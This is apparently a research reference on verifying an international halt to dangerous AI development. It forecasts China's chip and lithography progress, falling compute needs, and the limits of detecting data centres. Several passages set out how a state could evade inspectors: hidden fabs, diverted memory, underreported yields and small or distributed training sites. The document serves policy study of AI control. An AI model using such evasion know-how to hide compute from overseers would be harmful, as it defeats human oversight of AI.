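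Chip quality will limit Huawei for longer than chip quantity. SMIC's circuits are about half as dense as TSMC's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei said in September that its next generation, the Ascend 960, was three quarters ahead of schedule and due in early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). But only one version is due then, and The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* gives the third quarter of 2027 for the other. A better design gets more computing out of each unit of memory but does not give Huawei more memory.

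Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, which would give it denser chips without better machines. It has started with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack because a single defect can ruin one, and a stack needs every layer to work. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of very large chips would work, and only about 1 per cent of two-layer stacks made from them. However, US export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers.

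### Replacing the foreign machines

China makes its 7 nm chips on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes this to machines that China stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect, not to a domestic breakthrough. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use a layer of very pure water to focus the light more sharply. Chipmakers can use them to make 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm chips by printing each layer of a chip in several passes, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips.

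China now makes immersion machines too. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026) described the programme as moving towards limited commercial use. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which would take the domestic industry nine years to match at 20 a year. The new machines contain critical parts from Japan, and chipmakers may need many months to approve the machines for mass production, according to the Ukrainian business site bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

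China's EUV effort is much further behind. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the project had help from former ASML engineers and used parts from older machines. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

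Another Chinese company, Landau Flint, showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026. Its staff expected series production to take three to five years, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. But a light source is only one of the three main parts of an EUV machine. Commercial machines also need hundreds of watts of EUV light, while one of the company's smaller sources, which it says is close to commercial use, produces a little over 15 watts. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing EUV machines, but *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), on the same site, notes that he gave no date.

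### Why the forecasts range from 2028 to 2044

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target, through Jacobs | Prototype EUV machine makes working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project, through Jacobs | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, through AI Futures Project | DUV machines with no foreign parts, and EUV machines short of commercial use | By 2030 |
| UBS, through TrendForce | Immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028 to 2031 |
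| AI Futures Project | Chinese DUV machines in large-scale 7 nm chip production | 2032 to 2038 |
| UBS, through TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale 5 nm chip production | 2037 to 2044 |

Most of these dates are compatible. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so a Chinese prototype that makes a few chips in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale production around 2040. UBS expects Chinese firms to make immersion machines in quantity by about 2031 but does not say that the machines will be good enough for 7 nm chips, whereas the AI Futures Project's date is for commercial-scale production of chips of that quality.

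The AI Futures Project assumes that China will take about as long to commercialize EUV as the rest of the industry did, and estimates the date in two ways. The first counts from the start of development. Western EUV work began in earnest in 1997, and TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020, 23 years later. The same gap puts Chinese commercial production in 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, or in 2044 if it began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. The second compares China's best current machine with ASML's earlier ones. The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5 nm production. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

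The agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring, because both rely on the history of a single company. There are good reasons to think China could be faster. Its engineers know which approach worked and can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin. China can hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and take its machines apart. The state will pay for work before it makes commercial sense, and a Chinese maker of EUV machines could have customers for more than 100 machines a year, whereas ASML at first had customers for tens.

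There are also good reasons to expect a slower pace. ASML improved its machines by working for years with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whereas Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. ASML's suppliers were already the best in the world, but Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need, and a single lagging component could delay the whole project.

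The AI Futures Project treats its ranges as starting points and does not combine these considerations into a final forecast. Events since June slightly favour faster spread. SMIC had been testing a domestic immersion machine whose makers hoped to begin mass production "as early as 2027", and small-scale production began in 2026. This is a modest gain and does not involve EUV.

AI itself is the largest uncertainty. AI systems could write the software that lithography machines depend on, simulate experiments and eventually run them. If China gets AI systems that can do research, it could develop lithography faster than we would expect from ASML's history. The arrival date, A, and the closing date, C, would then be linked, and some of the progress in chipmaking would happen during the danger period, when it would most weaken a verification regime.

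### Losing leverage and losing sight of the chips

The spread of chipmaking weakens outside leverage over China and reduces visibility, meaning knowledge of how many AI chips exist and where they are. In the four-date test, leverage is most useful before the readiness date, R, when it might persuade Beijing to accept inspectors, although it could also discourage Beijing from leaving an agreement later. Visibility has to last until the end date, E.

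Outside governments are already losing leverage. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has confirmed that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero. Some of that is China's own choice, and McGuire thinks its refusal to import some American chips is almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. Outside governments now have stronger leverage further up the supply chain, through HBM, parts for lithography machines, and servicing of the ASML machines that SMIC depends on. If China's memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, the leverage from HBM could be mostly gone by 2030. The leverage from machines would last into the 2030s, which is roughly consistent with Ansari's range of 2032 to 2036 for mechanisms built into chips.

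Visibility, by contrast, can survive domestic Chinese production as long as China belongs to the agreement and opens its factories. It suffers if China joins but hides a factory, or if China stays out and other governments must rely on intelligence work. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen, and that China could hide a large computing cluster's power use among aluminium smelters. A third country outside the agreement could also start making chips, perhaps on machines bought from China. No country is close to doing this with Chinese machines now, since China needs all the machines it can build.

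A regime that left China out would therefore have a very short window if it aimed to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model was 100,000 chips, and Huawei's 2026 output alone would be enough for eight clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the same point about American competition with China, which it says depends on whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough compute rather than on the country's total. It adds that the requirement could rise to millions of chips by 2030, in which case denying China foreign chips would still keep it from the frontier.

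### Whether monitoring production would work

The main proposal for keeping visibility is to track chips from the factory onwards, as in the regime Barnett sketches. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence relies on the concentrated supply chain for this tracking, which is meant to stop smugglers from taking chips out of the regime.

China and the United States would lead the agreement together, and each could veto its decisions, so the plan needs leverage only over everyone else. The two countries would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refused to join. Taiwan, which many governments don't recognise as a state, could accept inspectors by a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

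Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A small Chinese industry would therefore still be worth inspecting, and old chips would still count even once new ones far outnumbered them. This is the right measure for a halt, and it is a demanding one. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which about 230 H100s could complete in 100 days at half their rated speed. That threshold is deliberately low, and some existing models exceed it, so a cheat with 230 chips could break the rules without building anything very dangerous. Still, inspectors would have to rule out a cluster of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is only about 11 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026.

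The concentration of advanced chipmaking has not by itself kept chips from embargoed customers. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI says Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of TSMC's wafers. If an embargoed customer could obtain that much from the world's best-known chipmaker, inspectors would have to check who receives the chips as well as count them.

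A hidden factory would be harder to catch, and it could be small. Each Ascend 950 contains two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds around 150 such pieces. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip illustration, about a third would work, enough for 25 chips, or 12 to 13 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then need about 8,000 wafers, or fewer than 700 a month for a year. That is about 1 per cent of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, which SemiAnalysis estimates at about 60,000 wafers a month.

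The AI Futures Project forecasts when commercial-scale production will begin because a company has to make money on its chips. A government with a secret programme doesn't need to make a profit, so it could use slow, unreliable machines and throw away most of its output. It could therefore evade inspectors several years before Chinese lithography became competitive. A trial production line might be enough, and prominent Chinese researchers and executives have proposed a 7 nm trial line using only Chinese equipment as a target for the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

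The hidden factory would also need memory, and for now inspectors would have the best chance of detecting it there. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200,000 Ascend 950s. In 2026 Huawei can get enough Chinese HBM for only about 240,000, so a cheat would have to divert more than 80 per cent of it, and anyone inspecting the memory plants would easily notice the shortage. If China's HBM output grows 18-fold by 2030, the same diversion would take around 5 per cent, which a plant could plausibly report as defective. Inspections would then be a much weaker check, even if every memory plant were open to inspectors.

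Faulty production also complicates verification at declared factories. If 35 per cent of a factory's chips work but its managers report 30 per cent, they could remove one working chip in seven without creating a discrepancy in the records. Inspectors therefore could not rely on declared failure rates and would have to monitor the machines that test the chips and the plants that package them. Comparing the numbers from the chip factory, the memory plant and the packaging plant would make it harder to falsify all three consistently.

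Lithography machines are also worth counting. Practically all the immersion machines in Chinese factories came from ASML or its Japanese rival Nikon, so inspectors could start from the companies' sales and servicing records. Those records would be imperfect, because Chinese engineers have bought used machines at auction. Chinese-built machines have no foreign records. If production goes to plan, there will be about 25 of them by the end of 2027. Inspectors who began work then could plausibly register them all, along with the factories that make them. If inspections began in the mid-2030s, there might be hundreds to register, with no reliable way of knowing where the earlier ones had gone.

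So monitoring production can still work after China stops depending on foreign suppliers, provided that inspectors arrive before much of the domestic industry exists and can enter the memory plants and the chipmaking-machine makers as well as the chip factories. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments could build them once they see what is at stake.

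American policy could affect the two kinds of loss in opposite ways. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and from servicing those they already have. It would slow China's expansion and so preserve some leverage. But it would give Chinese factories more reason to adopt domestic machines, and it would remove the foreign engineers who presumably know where many of the existing machines are.

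### Early, middle and late closing dates

No forecaster has estimated directly when visibility would be lost. The dates below are inferred from the forecasts of Chinese production and account only for the spread of chipmaking. Falling compute needs could make any of them earlier.

| Case | Closing date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | About 2030 | China's HBM output grows about as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Chinese immersion machines reach high volume by 2031, and some go to undeclared factories. Inspectors have not started work or cannot enter memory plants. |
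| Middle | About 2035 | Chinese machines can make 7 nm chips at scale by the mid-2030s. Inspectors register most of the industry in time but lose track of part of it. |
| Late | 2040 or later | Large-scale EUV production takes until about 2040. China joins early and lets inspectors into chip factories, memory plants and machine makers. |

The middle date is more a reasonable planning date than a best guess. It rests on a forecast of commercial production, which a secret programme wouldn't need, but such a programme would take time to set up and might be discovered. In the late case, the spread of chipmaking alone might never close the window, because inspectors would have followed the industry as it grew.

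The difference between these cases depends more on whether inspectors are present than on how quickly China masters EUV. If an agreement took effect at the end of 2029, as in the earlier illustration, verification would be useful for roughly a year in the early case and more than ten years in the late case.

Several events over the next few years would change these dates. The AI Futures Project considers the use of domestic machines in working factories the most valuable sign, and would mostly ignore announcements of new prototypes. If SMIC were making AI chips in quantity on domestic immersion machines by 2028, the middle date would be a few years earlier. If the 20 machines planned for 2027 were late, or still needed Japanese parts in 2030, it would be later. For memory, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of wafers it processes for HBM from 30,000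 a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Faster growth would make the early case more likely.

A working chip from the EUV prototype by 2028 would be impressive, but it would be better evidence about chipmaking in the 2040s than in the early 2030s. Exports of Chinese lithography machines would be more serious, because inspectors would have to search for factories well beyond China. The best news would be China declaring its factories and machines, even if only privately to the United States. Huawei's factories with unclear owners suggest that China won't do this soon.

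## How soon falling compute needs could outrun detection

The window can also close even if no one builds a new chip factory, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. A dangerous training run that fills an enormous data centre in one year may fit into an ordinary building a few years later. Inspectors could then count every chip that leaves the factories in Taiwan and China and still miss a violation, because a cheat would need only a small number of unregistered chips.

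The compute needed for dangerous AI could fall below what inspectors can detect much faster than chipmaking spreads. In the example below, this takes between seven months and two years from when dangerous AI first becomes possible. The time depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and how small a data centre inspectors can find, both of which are uncertain.

### From a yearly gain to a number of years

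Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that a fixed capability needs 1/g as much compute each year as it did the year before. If g is 3, a training run that needs 90,000 chips this year needs 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. The number of years until the need has fallen by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln g.

Compute needs fall tenfold in 3.3 years if efficiency doubles each year, or in one year if it improves 10x a year. At either rate, a hundredfold fall takes only twice as long, so a large safety margin lasts less time than its size suggests.

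The formula assumes that g stays constant and that the training run always lasts the same number of days, but a developer who can wait twice as long needs half as many chips.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers the longest period. It draws on more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute required for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

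Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal of capability from later stages, such as training models to reason step by step, so the figure is more useful as a record of past progress than as a forecast.

Still, other methods have produced similar estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x by Gundlach and colleagues, based on the falling prices of openly released models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a price-based figure of 3.2x, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. However, prices reflect the cost of running a model, while a training threshold depends on the compute needed to train one.

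Estimates from more recent models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about 6x a year.

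The estimate of k is the weak point. It comes from twelve of Meta's Llama models in three families, which give different results. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20x. With statistical error included, the range is from 1x, or no gain, to 50x. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Aaron Scher, a co-author of several of the verification proposals described earlier, used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index combining ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line showed the compute needed falling by 16x a year. An average using Scher's own weights was 57x a year, which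 the title rounds to 60x. After considering other research, Scher's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high figures easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests.

The individual trend lines are very noisy, however. Each is based on at most eight models, and the yearly reductions in compute they imply range from 2x to 30,000x. One of the steepest starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and Scher accepts that a week of research did not produce that reduction. Excluding Grok 3 and a similarly compute-heavy Llama model lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x.

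A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, which exaggerates the gains. The commenter still forecast that training compute needs would fall about 13x over the following year, while Scher forecast 20x. Both forecasts were for 29 September 2026, so anyone with current estimates of training compute can now check them, if the index still works the same way.

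Anson Ho, who led both academic studies, has since raised the estimate again. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. Ho acknowledges that these numbers might change from one day to the next.

| Source | What the figure measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for fixed performance, 2012 to 2023 | About 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
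| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for fixed capability, leaving out models that learned from stronger ones | About 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training stages | About 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a view of 20x |

### Which gain would apply to a cheat

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring two kinds of progress. Scher's catch-up rate measures how quickly followers reproduce what a leader has done. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements help a leader do something new, and it seems to be slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made that compute only 7.5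 times as effective. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

Followers can learn from a pioneer's model, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. Compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like pure algorithmic progress.

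How fast the compute needed for a dangerous model falls depends on whether anyone has already built one. If an agreement halts development before then, a cheat has no dangerous model to copy and has to develop one in secret. An efficiency gain of 3x to 6x a year then seems the more reasonable assumption, and perhaps less if most of the world's researchers have stopped. If the agreement starts after such a model exists, a cheat with access to its outputs or weights may benefit from the faster catch-up rate. A regime that misses its readiness condition would therefore also have less time before its window closes.

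A lack of know-how could slow a secret project further. The same study of "secret sauce" found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. If its compute needs fell 3x a year, a secret project with the worst methods would take almost four years to make up that difference. At 6x a year, it would take a little over two. This is an extreme case, since a state could recruit or spy on the best developers.

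The compute requirement may also not fall at a constant rate g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains, measured logarithmically at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the transformer that language models now use. Gains of that kind come in jumps, so inspectors could see the requirement barely move for several years and then drop tenfold after one discovery, leaving them little time to react.

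In the same experiments, better designs saved more compute in larger training runs. The transformer needed about 1/6 of the LSTM's compute in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and about 1/26 in a run 30 times as large. If this pattern holds, efficiency should improve more slowly for a cheater on a small cluster than for the large developers whose models supply most of the data. But the experiments were tiny, and applying them to modern models requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

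### Where inspectors lose sight of a data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which part of an agreement would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems: making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, that new chips go only to those data centres, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which a measure stops working.

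Lower thresholds mean more data centres to monitor and more expense, but there is no obvious point at which monitoring stops working. Inspectors watch each chip and, as a last resort, can have the power cut, which works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000.

While production is concentrated, inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, however many a violation takes. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a secret chip factory becomes more practical as violators need fewer and simpler chips, but they expect it to remain easier to find than the small data centre it would supply. The previous section's estimate that about 1 per cent of one company's capacity could fill a large cluster gives some reason to be less confident of this.

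As compute needs fall, detection of undeclared data centres fails first, because smaller ones are harder to identify. Satellites can reliably spot those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The server rating used earlier in this reference would put that many chips nearer 13 megawatts. These sites are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling looks much like that of other commercial buildings.

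There are also many more small sites than large ones to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. Given access, inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but checking every site above 0.1 megawatts would take a far bigger organisation.

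Records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is not a firm limit. They note that it rests on a single analysis of public data, which shows that satellites can find data centres of that size but not that smaller ones would escape detection. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The figure also assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site. They could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does, and they describe the evidence on this as thin. They also did not consider how the United States and China would each check that the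 other was enforcing the rules at home.

Better chips will also make the search harder. Satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity, so the detection limit is really a level of power use, 10 megawatts. If new chips did twice as much computing per watt, a site of that size would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Several proposed agreements would already require more than this. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make training illegal above a set number of operations, which is 10<sup>24</sup> in one, 10<sup>25</sup> in another and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two. By the previous section's conversion, reaching those limits in 100 days would take about 230, 2,300 and 230,000 H100s. Satellites could find the largest of these clusters, but inspectors would need declarations, chip records or informants to find the others.

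### The time between arrival and closing

Suppose the first dangerous model needs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the higher of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model, and inspectors can find any cluster of at least 10,000. The window then closes once the required cluster size falls tenfold.

| Yearly gain | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Initial need that would keep the window open for four years |
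|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 810,000 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13 million |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 655 million |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 130 billion |

If inspectors learned to find data centres a tenth as large, the time available would double (third column), but it would still be less than two years at the faster rates.

The last column uses the four-year danger period from the first section's illustration. The closing condition, C ≥ E, requires the initial need to be at least 10,000 × g<sup>4</sup> H100-equivalents. At 3x a year, the first dangerous training run would have to use at least 810,000 H100-equivalents. At 6x, it would have to use about 13 million, more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. At the two higher rates, no plausible starting point would be enough.

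The same calculation can be solved for the fastest efficiency gain that a regime could tolerate. With a tenfold margin and a four-year danger period, g can be no more than 10<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.8x a year. Every central estimate in the literature is higher. This arithmetic is the basis for Barnett's view that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research, which could lower g.

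If Barnett's lower figure is right, and the first dangerous model needs only 10,000 chips, there is no margin. Even the largest runs so far leave only a modest margin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says these runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of exactly that size would take about 23,000 H100s for 100 days, and with compute needs falling 3x a year, the same result would need fewer than 10,000 within about nine months.

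The date when falling compute needs would close the window depends on when dangerous AI arrives, whereas the spread of chipmaking has a rough calendar date. If a dangerous model that needed 100,000 chips became possible at the start of 2030, the window would close between mid-2030 and early 2032. That is well before the previous section's middle date of 2035 and about the same as its early date.

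Late arrival of dangerous AI could even lengthen the verification window. The report on AI safety puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5x a year. If that continued, and the first dangerous model used the largest cluster of its day, each year's delay would make its initial compute need five times as large. That extra margin would last about 1.5 years if compute needs then fell 3x a year, and 0.9 years if they fell 6x a year. This partly undercuts the argument that short timelines are good for verification. But growth at that pace cannot last indefinitely, and Ho notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. A dangerous model that arrives late might also come from a discovery that needs few chips.

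An early agreement would also help. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow after that. Any chips they miss remain a threat, though, because a stock that is too small for a dangerous run at first may later be large enough. If 5,000 H100-equivalents escaped the search and a dangerous run needed 100,000 at first, the hidden chips would be sufficient after 2.7 years if compute needs fell 3x a year, or after 1.7 years if they fell 6x a year.

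### Whether developers with the most compute stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. An access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, while a performance effect lets everyone do more with their existing budget. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

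Their examples show how quickly training becomes accessible to more people. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. On these figures, costs fell by a factor of between three and four a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware.

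The earlier formula also gives the length of the leader's head start. A developer with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would reach the same capability 4.2 years later if compute needs fell 3x a year, 2.6 years later at 6x and 1.1 years later at 60x. Pilz and colleagues regard this as the time society has to prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratory equipment or using the leaders' models to strengthen defences. The head start might be longer in practice, because leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret.

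As the first section explains, the head start helps an agreement on safety rules much more than it helps a halt. Pilz and colleagues observe that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, because followers keep improving until they reach it too. A halt creates such a ceiling by law.

Pilz and colleagues largely accept this limit, saying that monitoring compute and using advanced models for defence may both be inadequate if AI above a certain level is inherently uncontrollable or lets an individual do great harm. They suggest governments may then need moratoria on particular areas of research.

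### Whether dangerous uses still need large clusters

A cheater who trains a dangerous model on 5,000 chips still has only 5,000 chips to run it on. How much this limit protects everyone else depends on the kind of danger the model poses.

If the main fear is that AI systems will do AI research and produce much more capable successors, quantity matters a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the number of effective AI researchers as

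K × C<sup>γ</sup>,

where K is the amount of compute available for running models, C here stands for their capability, and γ sets how strongly capability raises the quality of their work. At equal capability, a site with a hundredth of the compute has a hundredth of the research workforce. It would also have less compute for experiments. Ho reports that many ideas which work in small tests fail in large training runs, so a small site could not easily tell which of its discoveries were real.

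I think this would slow a secret project considerably, but a project under a halt would not need to be fast, because no lawful competitor would be racing it. It could also gain from improvements that don't depend on scale, and Ho thinks much of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Replacing a large part of a country's workforce, or running millions of copies of a model for surveillance, would need large data centres that inspectors could find, but using a model to help design one weapon would not need facilities of that size. Some specialised systems need little compute even to train. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which came out in the same year.

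Newer methods make the distinction between training and use less clear. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that if larger pre-training runs stopped driving progress, more companies could build frontier models and laws based on training compute would fit them badly. Models that reason for longer before answering have since become normal, and they move some compute from training to use. According to Barnett, if dangerous performance takes a lot of compute at the time of use, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch, but if it takes little, inspectors have to monitor model use on small clusters too.

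### Training across many sites

The calculations so far assume that a cheater can use only as much compute as fits in one data centre too small to detect. That holds only if a training run has to take place at one site. Distributed training could spread the work over several buildings that are each too small to notice, although it does not reduce the total compute.

The evidence that distributed training can work at frontier scale is still weak. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Kryś and colleagues, who report that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents. The largest open models have around one terabyte of weights, which makes them about a hundred times as big if each parameter takes one byte. Kryś and colleagues find it unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with the frontier,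 but Ansari warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

In August 2026, Barnett still treated distributed training as a possible threat to a future agreement, and suggested limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may contain or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Either would increase the number of sites inspectors have to visit.

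If distributed training does catch up, the total number of unregistered chips in a country would matter most, however small the sites that hold them. Satellites would help much less, and records of who bought each chip would be more useful. Inspectors would have the best chance of keeping the total low if they began registering chips before many more were sold. A late start would therefore be harder to repair than if every dangerous training run had to fill one large building.

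## When dangerous AI might arrive

Before a government can estimate when dangerous AI will arrive (A), it has to decide which of the milestones that forecasters track is dangerous enough to need verified limits. Fully automated AI research fits that description best, and in November 2026 one well-known group of forecasters moved its estimate for that milestone to some point in 2027. No verification regime is likely to be working by then.

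### Which event counts as arrival

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The third, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

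An automated coder would speed up AI research, but people would still choose which ideas to pursue. A superhuman AI researcher could build its own successors without people, so it is the natural marker of danger for governments that fear AI improving itself beyond anyone's control. TED-AI would be too late a marker for them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects a company with a superhuman AI researcher to use it to build TED-AI quickly.

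Governments worried about other risks might choose an earlier event as the arrival of dangerous AI. An AI doesn't need to be a superhuman researcher to help design a weapon. Under Barnett's definition, a system is dangerous if it could substantially help develop a harmful system, which an automated coder might well be able to do.

A still more cautious definition would put arrival in the past. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is reached when AI has plausibly made the company's progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs Cotra, examined the company's own risk assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's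 Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

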